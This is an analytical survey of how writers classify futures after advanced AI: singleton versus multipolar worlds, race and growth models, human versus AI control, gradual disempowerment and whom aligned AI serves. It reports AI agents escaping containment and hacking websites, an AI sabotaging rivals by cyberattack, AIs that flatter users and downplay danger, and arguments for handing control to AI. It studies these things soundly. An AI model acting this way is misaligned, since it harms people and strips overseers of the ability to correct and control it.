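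### What AI progress in 2026 has changed

All these forecasts predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, which have made AI-Fizzle hard to defend. In 2023, Aaronson said he had included it because training data might be a fundamental bottleneck. Without a new approach, he explained, AI might never do more than mix and match ideas from the internet, and so might never discover revolutionary new science.

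On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, which *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) ranks among the biggest events in mathematical history. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She told him that the AI had invented a completely new and bizarre code, and called it "alien craziness". Another result is a faster way to multiply large grids of numbers, found by a completely different approach from earlier ones. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, an achievement far beyond recombining ideas from the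 internet.

A defender of AI-Fizzle could still argue that AI may be brilliant at mathematics but too expensive for most jobs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But he now sees no real uncertainty that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI, which is hard to reconcile with a fizzle. A war or a ban could stop further progress, but people would probably keep using the AI they already had, and the result would look more like Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

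Futurama has held up better, because Aaronson and Barak already expected AI to prove hard theorems in that world. Moshkovitz can imagine mathematics becoming heavenly for people with creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out, which fits Futurama's picture of AI as a tool. Aaronson counts AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites among the old warnings that have come true. Such agents fit Futurama less well but don't rule it out, since it includes some AIs that people have to treat as potential adversaries.

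The two extreme worlds, Singularia and Paperclipalypse, are still possible. Aaronson believes that the Singularity "has already started" but is very unevenly distributed, and mentions that he still unloads the dishwasher. Both worlds require AIs that don't depend on humans for hardware and energy, and OpenAI's computing bill suggests that current AIs still do.

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, November 2026) presents a new tree with six questions and ten endings. On the branch where progress fizzles before superintelligence, Borretti still asks whether AI will automate almost all jobs, so its outcomes now resemble Futurama and AI-Dystopia. Borretti also gives more detail about causes on the superintelligent branch, asking whether people solve alignment, whether AIs follow their operators' intentions or an impersonal system of values, and, if they follow their operators, how many superintelligences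 there are.

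## One dominant power or many as the main division

Borretti considers the number of superintelligences only at the end of one branch, but other writers would start with it. The blog post *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) sorts futures after AGI into two types. In the monotheistic type, a single AI ends up controlling everything. In the polytheistic type, many AIs of roughly equal power coexist for a long time, either as a few rivals or as a huge population that trades and competes.

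One reason to start with this division is that it affects how people should prepare. If one AI will control everything (a singleton), its makers have to align it correctly on the first attempt, and a developer who arrives a few months late may have no influence at all. If many AIs will coexist (a multipolar world), developers can learn from a flawed first AGI and build better ones, and a developer who is a few months late loses some market share. Under a singleton, people also keep their property only if the singleton lets them, so people who write about wages and investment after AGI usually assume a multipolar world.

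### What a singleton could do

Bostrom argues that every kind of singleton could solve global coordination problems. Two rival states might both want to stop an arms race but keep building weapons because neither can trust the other to stop. A single authority over both could end the race. It could also prevent a rush into space in which settlers use up shared resources to get ahead of one another.

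Competition could also change which AIs hold power. Suppose 99% of resources belong to AIs that spend some of their income on helping humans and grow by 90% a year, and the other 1% belong to AIs that reinvest everything and grow by 100%. After 90 years, the AIs that reinvest everything own about half of the total, and after 180 years they own 99%, although no AI has changed its goals or attacked anybody. Bostrom's remedy is a singleton that changes what evolution selects for. It could, for instance, tax the AIs that don't help humans.

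Human workers face a similar problem. Once an AI can do a job for $1 an hour, a person who needs $10 an hour to live can't compete. If many firms can copy the AI, competition between them pushes the price down towards the cost of running it. Robin Hanson describes such a world in detail in *The Age of Em*, where emulated human brains ("ems") do nearly all the work for wages close to what it costs to run them. A singleton could support everyone who had lost their wages. A power with rivals could too, but it would then grow more slowly than rivals that didn't.

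### Fixing values for good

A singleton could also make its values permanent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) describes how a dominant power might do this with AGI. The power would write a constitution, train an AGI to enforce it, and put that AGI in charge of the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions still interpreted the constitution the same way. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

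The usual causes of political change would then be much weaker. Leaders could live indefinitely, or design successors who shared their values, and no foreign competitor could overtake them. A government wouldn't need all these advantages at the start. If it could secure itself for ten years, it might use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

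Some definitions of lock-in require a singleton. *What is lock-in?* reports a 2021 definition by the physicist Jess Riedel, in which values are locked in if there is an AGI singleton whose values don't change over time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), which Riedel wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman, drops this requirement. It counts a feature of the world as locked in once people can be much less uncertain about how it will turn out in the long run.

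Lock-in is easier to achieve under a singleton, but it is also possible in a world with several powers. Two countries could build AGIs that enforced a treaty between them forever, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AIs obeyed it. Alternatively, defence could become so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone else. Forethought's example is a galaxy in which whoever settles a star system first can hold it indefinitely.

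The strongest argument against a singleton is that nobody outside could correct its mistakes. Bostrom points out that when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can copy what works elsewhere. A bad singleton would remove these protections. A multipolar world also offers some protection against a misaligned AI, because a majority of aligned AIs might contain it. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* compares this to how societies cope with criminals, and adds that containment could fail if attack were much easier than defence.

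### When a lead grows and when it fades

Whether one power comes to dominate depends partly on whether the leader is growing faster than its rivals or only started earlier. If two developers start level, and one doubles its capability every year while the other does so every two years, then after ten years the first has doubled ten times and the second five, which makes the first 2¹⁰ / 2⁵ = 32 times as capable. If both double every year but one is a year behind, the leader remains twice as capable throughout the ten years.

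In the second case, a shorter doubling time widens the gap. When both developers grow at the same rate, the ratio of their capabilities is 2^(lead ÷ doubling time). A one-year lead gives a ratio of 2 if capability doubles every year, 16 if it doubles every three months, and 4,096 if it doubles every month. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that an AI could take over only if its capability doubled in much less time than its lead over the next developer.

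In January 2026, the post's author leaned weakly against this, because developers often needed three to six months to train a new model and would complete only a few rounds of improvement before a close rival caught up. The author also expected each round to yield less than the one before. Neither point is settled, and by October, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) described the early stages of self-reinforcing progress as arguably already visible, because AI engineering now relies heavily on coding agents.

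A lead can also widen when everyone follows the same growth path, if growth keeps getting faster. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Forethought considers economies in which machines build more machines, so that a larger economy grows at a higher rate. It uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed. With k = 0.05 and starting outputs of 2 and 1, the results are:

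| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 10, so actual growth would have to slow before then. By that time, though, the smaller economy might no longer matter.

Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the countries in the rest of the world traded with one another, they would grow faster than the United States. One country would therefore need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

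Copying is a more serious obstacle. Chinese developers built DeepSeek-R1 by adapting American training techniques, and buyers of a robot can take it apart to copy it. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. If their AIs directed workers in German factories, the robots built there would be in Germany, as would any robots those robots built. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. It doubts that a country would readily do this, since it would have to block profitable sales by its own companies.

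A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected much less copying because, if superintelligent AIs replaced an AI company's staff, no human employee would know its secrets and no human spy could join. The commenter concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good argument that spying would be harder, but it doesn't address the copying of products the country has already sold.

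A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim most of the rest of that energy before others could catch up, and it would keep that advantage even after technology stopped improving.

### Simulating the race

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, combines many of these forces in a model of two economies, a leader and a follower. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. Copying and catching up narrow the gaps. But better AI leads to wider deployment, deployment produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

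In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. The lead then grows if βρ > λₓλ_z. Here β measures how strongly deployment improves AI, and ρ how strongly better AI increases deployment. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and deployment would close by themselves. If both rates are 0.2 a year, λₓλ_z is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. When they are both 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

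Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. Depending on the settings, the follower was on course to catch up in 20% to 24% of the runs, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62%. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but had little effect on how often the follower caught up.

These shares depend heavily on the values Sytsma allowed and are not forecasts. One number governs whether better AI speeds up its own improvement, which happens when the number is positive. Sytsma drew it uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so it was positive in about five eighths of all runs. It was positive in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs with a hundredfold gap. A range from −0.5 to 0.3 would presumably have produced far fewer extreme gaps.

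The remaining 82 runs show that a leader could pull away through deployment and investment alone. In those runs the hundredfold gap usually took longer to appear, which would give the follower more time to respond. Sytsma also found that followers gained much more by acting while the gap was still small.

### From a large lead to supremacy

A country with 100 times its rival's income isn't yet a singleton, because the rival may still be able to defend itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its owner take over the world. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would provide such an advantage. His example was the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive against Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest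 army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is weak evidence of what such a lead would achieve against a nuclear-armed country.

It is hard to say whether one power could dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat these efforts and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Other analysts expect spies to erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, justified or not, could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

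An AI might instead try to stop its rivals from developing at all. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* considers a cyberattack the fastest method, since an intruder could delete a competitor's models or quietly introduce bugs that made them worse. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long for an AI with a lead of only a few months. CNAS objects more generally that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence, which could sometimes be unworkable.

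Who builds the AI also affects whether one power comes to dominate. In *AGI and World Government* (2026), Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a world government in practice if it reached superintelligence quickly enough. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government could monitor it and take it over. A national project would face threats of war from other countries, which could also withhold parts needed to make chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop. The arguments for a singleton are therefore strongest where progress is fast, the lead is long and the leader has powerful allies, but none of them shows that such a leader could safely disarm a nuclear power.

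### Good and bad worlds of both types

The number of powers in a world is a poor guide to whether people would want to live there. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. Forethought notes that moving from one ruler to a government that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million. Extending representation from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion multiplies it by only another ten or so. All of these arrangements are singletons, so classifying worlds by the number of powers doesn't distinguish between them.

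Forethought's proposals for a shared AGI project also show how much would remain to be decided. Forethought suggests a temporary agreement among democracies, which they would renegotiate after a set number of years. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Changing either the time limit or the voting rule could produce a very different government, but the project would still be a singleton if nobody could challenge it.

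Multipolar worlds can also be good or bad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, because the results depend on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions. Life under a few powers would be much better if they respected their citizens' rights. The number of powers is more useful for judging how easily people could recover from a bad outcome, since people in a multipolar world may have somewhere else to go.

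### A lasting arrangement or a phase

A world with several powers may later have only one. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with international organisations above them. Surveillance and AI could continue this trend, although cryptography might make centralised control harder. If Bostrom is right, many multipolar worlds are early stages of a singleton, and the two categories may describe the same world at different dates.

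Powers could merge by conquest or by agreement. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a version of the *AI 2027* scenario in which the leading American AI and its Chinese rival agree to divide the world. Forethought describes a slower route in which 51 of 100 equal powers form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Members who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc, but a shared ideology could persuade them that their bloc would never split.

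But a multipolar world could last if conquest became impossible, as in the star systems example. An author who uses this axis should therefore give a date. "Several powers ten years after superintelligence" is a clearer category than "several powers", and it leaves open what happens later.

Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that a moral code counts as one if enough people follow it and can enforce it on everyone else. A world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same basic values also counts. Independent countries that cooperated well enough would therefore be a singleton, not a multipolar world. This makes the claim that singletons can solve coordination problems partly true by definition, and the claim gives no reason to prefer a central government over a treaty that works.

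### Different numbers of powers in different domains

Power over AI has more than one source. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain and found that it rises towards the raw materials. A country with a near-monopoly on refining can restrict exports even if it has no leading AI company. The study draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power.

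One country could have the only superintelligence while another refines nearly all the materials for the chips it runs on and five have nuclear weapons. On RAND's centralisation axis, which concerns who develops AGI, this world would be centralised. Someone who counted nuclear powers would call it multipolar. Under Bostrom's definition, it would be a singleton only if the first country could use its AI to overcome both the shortage of materials and the nuclear weapons.

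## Human control or AI control as the main division

Either people or an AI could run a world government, and the same is true of each power in a multipolar world. Some authors therefore start by asking instead whether humans can still decide what AI systems do with the world, and change their minds later.

### The case for putting control first

The best argument for dividing outcomes first by whether humans or AI have control is that people make mistakes. If they can reverse their decisions, a bad law or a badly designed AI does harm only until someone fixes it. Druzin and colleagues contrast superintelligence with climate change, where people can learn by trial and error. With superintelligence, people may have only one chance, because they might never regain control after losing it.

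This argument depends on how likely people are to repair a bad society and how likely they are to spoil a good one. Suppose that every generation lives in either a good society or a bad one, and that people have a 40% chance of repairing a bad society by the next generation and a 10% chance of spoiling a good one. In the long run, 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of generations will live in a good society. Giving an AI permanent power would improve on this only if the AI had more than an 80% chance of ruling well. If people were as likely to spoil a good society as to repair a bad one, the threshold would fall to 50%.

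The model leaves out irreparable mistakes. If humans in control also had a 1% chance of destroying themselves in each generation, they would have a 37% chance of lasting 100 generations. The case for human control is therefore strong if most human errors are repairable and nobody can tell beforehand which AIs would rule well. It is much weaker if people with advanced technology are likely to destroy themselves sooner or later.

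### Control crossed with alignment

Druzin and colleagues combine control with alignment in a grid, and count every cell except the best one as some kind of failure:

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| **In control** | Humans control a very powerful AI, and it promotes human flourishing (best) | The AI sometimes acts against human interests, but humans can step in and modify it (third) |
| **Loss of control** | Humans can't control the AI, but it improves human welfare (arguably second) | The AI acts deeply against human interests, and nobody can stop it (worst) |

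They consider only the worst cell catastrophic. They rank alignment without control above control without alignment, and see alignment as a failsafe in case people lose control.

The ranking follows almost directly from the descriptions of the cells, which define the uncontrolled AI as good for people and the controlled one as harmful. The comparison looks different if the cells are starting points. People who control a misaligned AI can repair it and move to the best cell. People who have lost control of an aligned AI can't choose to move, and they end up in the worst cell if its goals change or if it only seemed aligned. Anyone who doubts that people could verify a superintelligence's goals would probably swap the two middle ranks.

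But the grid also assumes that human control will last in the cell where the AI is misaligned. Controlling a hostile superintelligence for centuries could be extremely difficult, and a single escape would also lead to the worst cell. The order of the middle ranks therefore depends on whether the AI's good behaviour or people's control over it is more likely to last.

### The five outcomes in *Stages of Survival*

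thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, also sorts futures by control, but then asks whether they end in catastrophe instead of whether the AI is aligned. The table matches his five outcomes with the nearest cells of the grid:

| Outcome | Nearest cell in the grid |
|---|---|
| The world permanently lacks AGI (the "Dune solution") | None |
| Humans keep control of AGIs indefinitely and avoid catastrophe | In control, aligned or misaligned |
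| Humans keep control and cause a catastrophe | None |
| Aligned AGIs take control, without catastrophe | Loss of control, aligned |
| AGIs take control, with catastrophe | Loss of control, misaligned |

The "Dune solution" takes its name from Frank Herbert's novels, in which people have revolted against thinking machines and banned them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, reads the ban as a political measure to stop people from handing their judgement, and with it their sovereignty, to machines.

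The grid has no cell for a catastrophe that humans cause while in control. An AI that helped a dictator exterminate a population would be under human control and aligned with its principal, but it would not promote human flourishing. thezvi has a category for this outcome but treats it as outside the scope of the post.

The rest of the post describes the stages that might lead to these outcomes. At first, nobody has a model that could become an AGI. Later there are AGIs under human control, then a mixture of controlled and uncontrolled ones, and finally AGIs that control the future. At each stage there may be one system, a few, or many.

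Thezvi expects the world, by default, to move forward through these stages and from few systems to many. If AGIs were widely available, some owners would free theirs on purpose, as people tried to "free" Sydney, an erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Other owners would loosen their control to get ahead of competitors. Lasting human control is easier to imagine with a single AGI, or with a few whose owners coordinate. Even if people knew how to align AIs, thezvi expects a "continuous pull" towards losing control. People would have to keep choosing human control over AI rule, which could continue without anyone choosing it again.

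One reader objected that AGI might not be very powerful. An AGI might be as capable as Einstein but need half a data centre to run, and improving itself might only double its abilities. A few such AIs might become dictators, largely by luck, and the resulting world wouldn't clearly fit any of the five outcomes. This objection is fair for a scheme about AGI but weaker for one about superintelligence, which by definition outperforms large human organisations.

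### Three meanings of control

Both schemes treat control as something people either have or lack. But the word can refer to at least three things:

- legal authority, where the law gives people the final say
- the practical ability to reverse, where people could change what AIs are doing if they tried, at a cost they could bear
- actual influence, where people's wishes really do shape what happens

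Legal authority is the easiest form of control for humans to keep. Chesterman lists the option of a law that only humans and their institutions can be legal persons, and this could remain law however powerful AI became. But he points out that licences, liability and sanctions all depend on the state's ability to compel obedience, which a superintelligence might evade.

Whether people can reverse AI control in practice depends on how much disruption that would cause, as well as on technology. Druzin and colleagues describe an AI so deeply built into power grids, communications and finance that switching it off would disrupt civilisation. People might then never dare to use the off switch, even if it worked.

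*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, which is closest to actual influence. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but goes hungry because he can't cook. Similarly, people could command every AI and still fail to get what they want, or get what they want without commanding any. Control in this sense also varies with the person and the level of the decision, since someone may run a household but have no say in government. Chin and colleagues add that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts society badly enough. None of the five outcomes in *Stages of Survival* covers such a world.

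Three of Tegmark's twelve scenarios show how much the choice of meaning matters:

| Scenario | Legal authority | Practical ability to reverse | Actual influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved god | Yes, for its controllers | Yes, for its controllers, while it stays confined | Yes, for its controllers |
| Protector god | Yes | No | In part |
| Benevolent dictator | No | No | Over their own lives, but not over how the world is run |

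The protector god is the hardest scenario to classify. Human governments presumably still pass laws, and most of their decisions have the usual effects. But the AI intervenes when it sees fit, and people can't overrule an AI they don't know exists. The scenario belongs with the enslaved god if "control" means legal authority, but with the benevolent dictator if it means the ability to reverse the AI's decisions.

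Under the dictator, people can choose a sector to live in and achieve most of their everyday goals, so they have a good deal of control in Chin and colleagues' sense, but they have none over the arrangement itself. This does not settle whether they are permanently disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it.

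### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize it. In their view, economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which keeps them from neglecting people too badly, but AI could remove that need.

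About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. As AI improves, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to faster and cheaper rivals. People then lose their wages, and with them most of their influence over what the economy produces.

People could lose economic influence even while their living standards rise. If the economy grew to 20 times its present size while consumer spending doubled and the population stayed the same, people would consume twice as much on average, but consumer spending would fall from 70% to 7% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

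Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AIs can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could outlast the people it harmed. AI companions, therapists and teachers could also be so patient and affectionate that people gradually stopped turning to one another.

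States need citizens for taxes, administration and defence, and soldiers and police can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to today's oil-rich states, which can give less attention to their citizens because they don't depend on their taxes. With automated police and soldiers, such a state would have even less to fear from the public. Elections might continue, but AIs would advise the politicians, draft the laws and carry them out.

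Each system may fail to keep the others in check. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

Humanity could lose control of the future in this way even if every AI did exactly what its operator asked and so belonged in the best cell of Druzin and colleagues' grid. An author who uses control as an axis therefore has to specify whether it means control of each AI or control of the future. In this scenario, people would first lose actual influence, then the practical ability to reverse course, and they might never lose legal authority.

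According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they have to compete with autonomous AIs. During the earlier period, a human could still be nominally in charge of every team.

### Replies to the argument

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which its author describes as very rough notes. It accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own capital. If AIs owned nothing, all income would go to humans. If AIs earned money, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to people. Humans with money would also remain the main customers for culture, and could reward whatever helped them flourish.

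The author accepts that this would do little for people without capital. The post mainly claims that power would become concentrated in a few humans instead of humans losing it altogether. If alignment were solved, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful superintelligent advisers who would warn them if they were about to lose everything. The author guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If that is right, many apparent losses of human control would be changes in which humans have control.

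Warnings may not be enough if acting on them alone is too risky for anyone. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors imagines several small states in an arms race, each with its own AGI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first, preventing a settlement. The author isn't certain which would happen. The crux, in the author's view, is whether such problems become easier or harder to solve when everyone gets smarter together, and nobody has good evidence on that yet.

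*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to construct the most convincing version of the argument. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several rival blocs. Their AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and cautious people own a shrinking share of the economy because they use AI less. The author found this version more convincing than expected, but doubts that AIs would stay only partly aligned, since millions of superintelligent AIs could be working on alignment.

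Another criticism is that people would fight back. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that limits it. People act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of losing control could similarly cause protests, bans or open conflict well before AI could displace everyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress resistance. That would be a problem late in the process, but it doesn't explain why early resistance would fail.

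*How to Count AIs* (2026), which considers legal entities through which AIs could accumulate resources, argues that voters would retain the power to ban AI from critical sectors or to allow only trustworthy AI companies to grow large. This works if elected governments can still enforce their decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated institutions that come to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay. Without safeguards, these institutions passed the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting AI decisions postponed this to between 25 and 35 years but did not prevent it. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but it is weak evidence that real institutions would decline this way, because Sahoo built the mechanisms of decline into the model.

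### Never building it, or letting it rule

The division between human and AI control has become central to the public debate. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading lab should be willing to make the same commitment. In the terms of *Stages of Survival*, they prefer a world that permanently lacks superintelligence to one in which aligned AIs are in control.

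Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes part of their reason: even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. A year earlier, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able both to align and to control it, a standard that only the best cell of the grid meets.

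Altman and Brockman propose that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The proposal doesn't specify where to set that limit or who would check that labs comply. Monitoring would help people notice a disobedient AI and reverse what it had done. It would do much less against gradual disempowerment, in which people could watch every model follow its instructions and still lose their influence.

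Others think that insisting on human control could be a disaster. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control to aligned AI. It compares leaving humans in charge in a world with aligned AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, raises a more general doubt. He argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, so some forms of control over AIs may not be good either.

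The two sides are closer than they seem, because people can delegate a decision without giving up control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that humans do this routinely and keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. A government could let an aligned AI run its health service for decades and still be able to dismiss it. Supporters of human control could accept much of this kind of delegation, but they would object to a handover that nobody could undo, or to an AI so far beyond people that they couldn't tell whether to dismiss it. Supporters of a handover would answer that truthful AIs could explain the choice, but people would have to trust the explanation.

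## Whom an aligned superintelligence serves

An aligned AI can have any principal, so the aligned cells of a grid can contain very different worlds. People who would hand power to an aligned AI presumably don't mean one that serves a dictator. Druzin and colleagues avoid this problem by including human welfare in their descriptions of those cells, which in effect makes humanity the principal.

### Direct and social alignment

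In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI is directly aligned if its goals fit those of its operator, regardless of how it affects other people. It is socially aligned if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Mark builds a system that keeps people engaged on a social network but also makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and changes nothing, the system is directly aligned but socially misaligned. They point out that several well-known definitions of alignment refer to what "we" want without specifying who "we" are.

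Social alignment is difficult because society often has no consistent preference. Suppose three people rank three futures:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Settle space | Stay on Earth | Live as software |
| Ben | Stay on Earth | Live as software | Settle space |
| Cleo | Live as software | Settle space | Stay on Earth |

Two of the three prefer space to Earth, two prefer Earth to software, and two prefer software to space. Whichever future an AI chooses, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining individual rankings can meet a few mild conditions and always produce a consistent group ranking, unless one person decides everything.

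Korinek and Balwit therefore set a lower standard, under which a socially aligned AI never contradicts what society generally agrees on. Larger groups tend to agree on less. *Aligned with Whom?* suggests that nearly all of humanity agrees that extinction should be avoided and that people should be given enough to live on if all human workers are replaced. An AI could respect both points and still choose any of the three futures above.

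### Eight possible principals

These are the main candidates, with the kind of world each implies:

| Principal | World it implies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Everyone lives as that person wishes | Other people matter only if the principal cares about them |
| A company | Its owners or managers receive most of the gains | Customers and rivals depend on whatever laws still bind the company |
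| A state | Its government decides who benefits | The government may not represent its citizens, and foreigners have no say |
| Each user | Many AIs pursue conflicting wishes | Users can harm one another and people who have no AI |
| All living humans | A compromise among billions of people | They disagree, and future generations have no say |
| An idealised version of human wishes | What people would choose if they were wiser | Nobody knows beforehand what that is |
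| All sentient beings | Animals, and any AIs that have experiences, count too | Humans may have to give up a great deal |
| Moral truth | The best world by the correct moral standard | There may be no such standard, and people may hate the result |

A scheme also has to specify what it means for the AI to serve its principal. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between following people's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and their values. Suppose a gambling addict tells an AI to place a bet. An AI that follows instructions or revealed preferences would place it, while one that serves the addict's interests would probably refuse. Combining each of Gabriel's six options with each of the first five principals in the table already gives 30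 kinds of aligned AI.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a common view is that an AI with several principals should satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible. But Gabriel warns that people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Someone who has always been poor may ask for little, so an AI that simply added up preferences could give the poorest people the least.

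Gabriel also argues against trying to build in the one true morality. Even someone who had found it could not expect to persuade everybody by evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. A powerful AI that followed it would impose one group's values on everyone else. Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles instead, and considers three:

- **Existing agreement.** Many traditions support human rights, each for its own reasons. Rights not to be harmed have the widest support but leave most decisions open.
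- **Choice behind a veil of ignorance.** People would choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. They might insist that AI benefit the world's worst-off people most.
- **Voting or adding up views.** People could vote on an AI's basic rules, or the AI could combine their views continuously, which runs into the problem Arrow identified.

All three treat humanity as the principal, but they could produce very different worlds. An AI that only had to respect people's rights against harm might leave billions of them poor, which an AI that had to give the most help to the worst-off could not do.

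### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for having a superintelligence serve an idealised version of human wishes. Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. A superintelligence would make the same kind of correction for all of humanity by working out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be.

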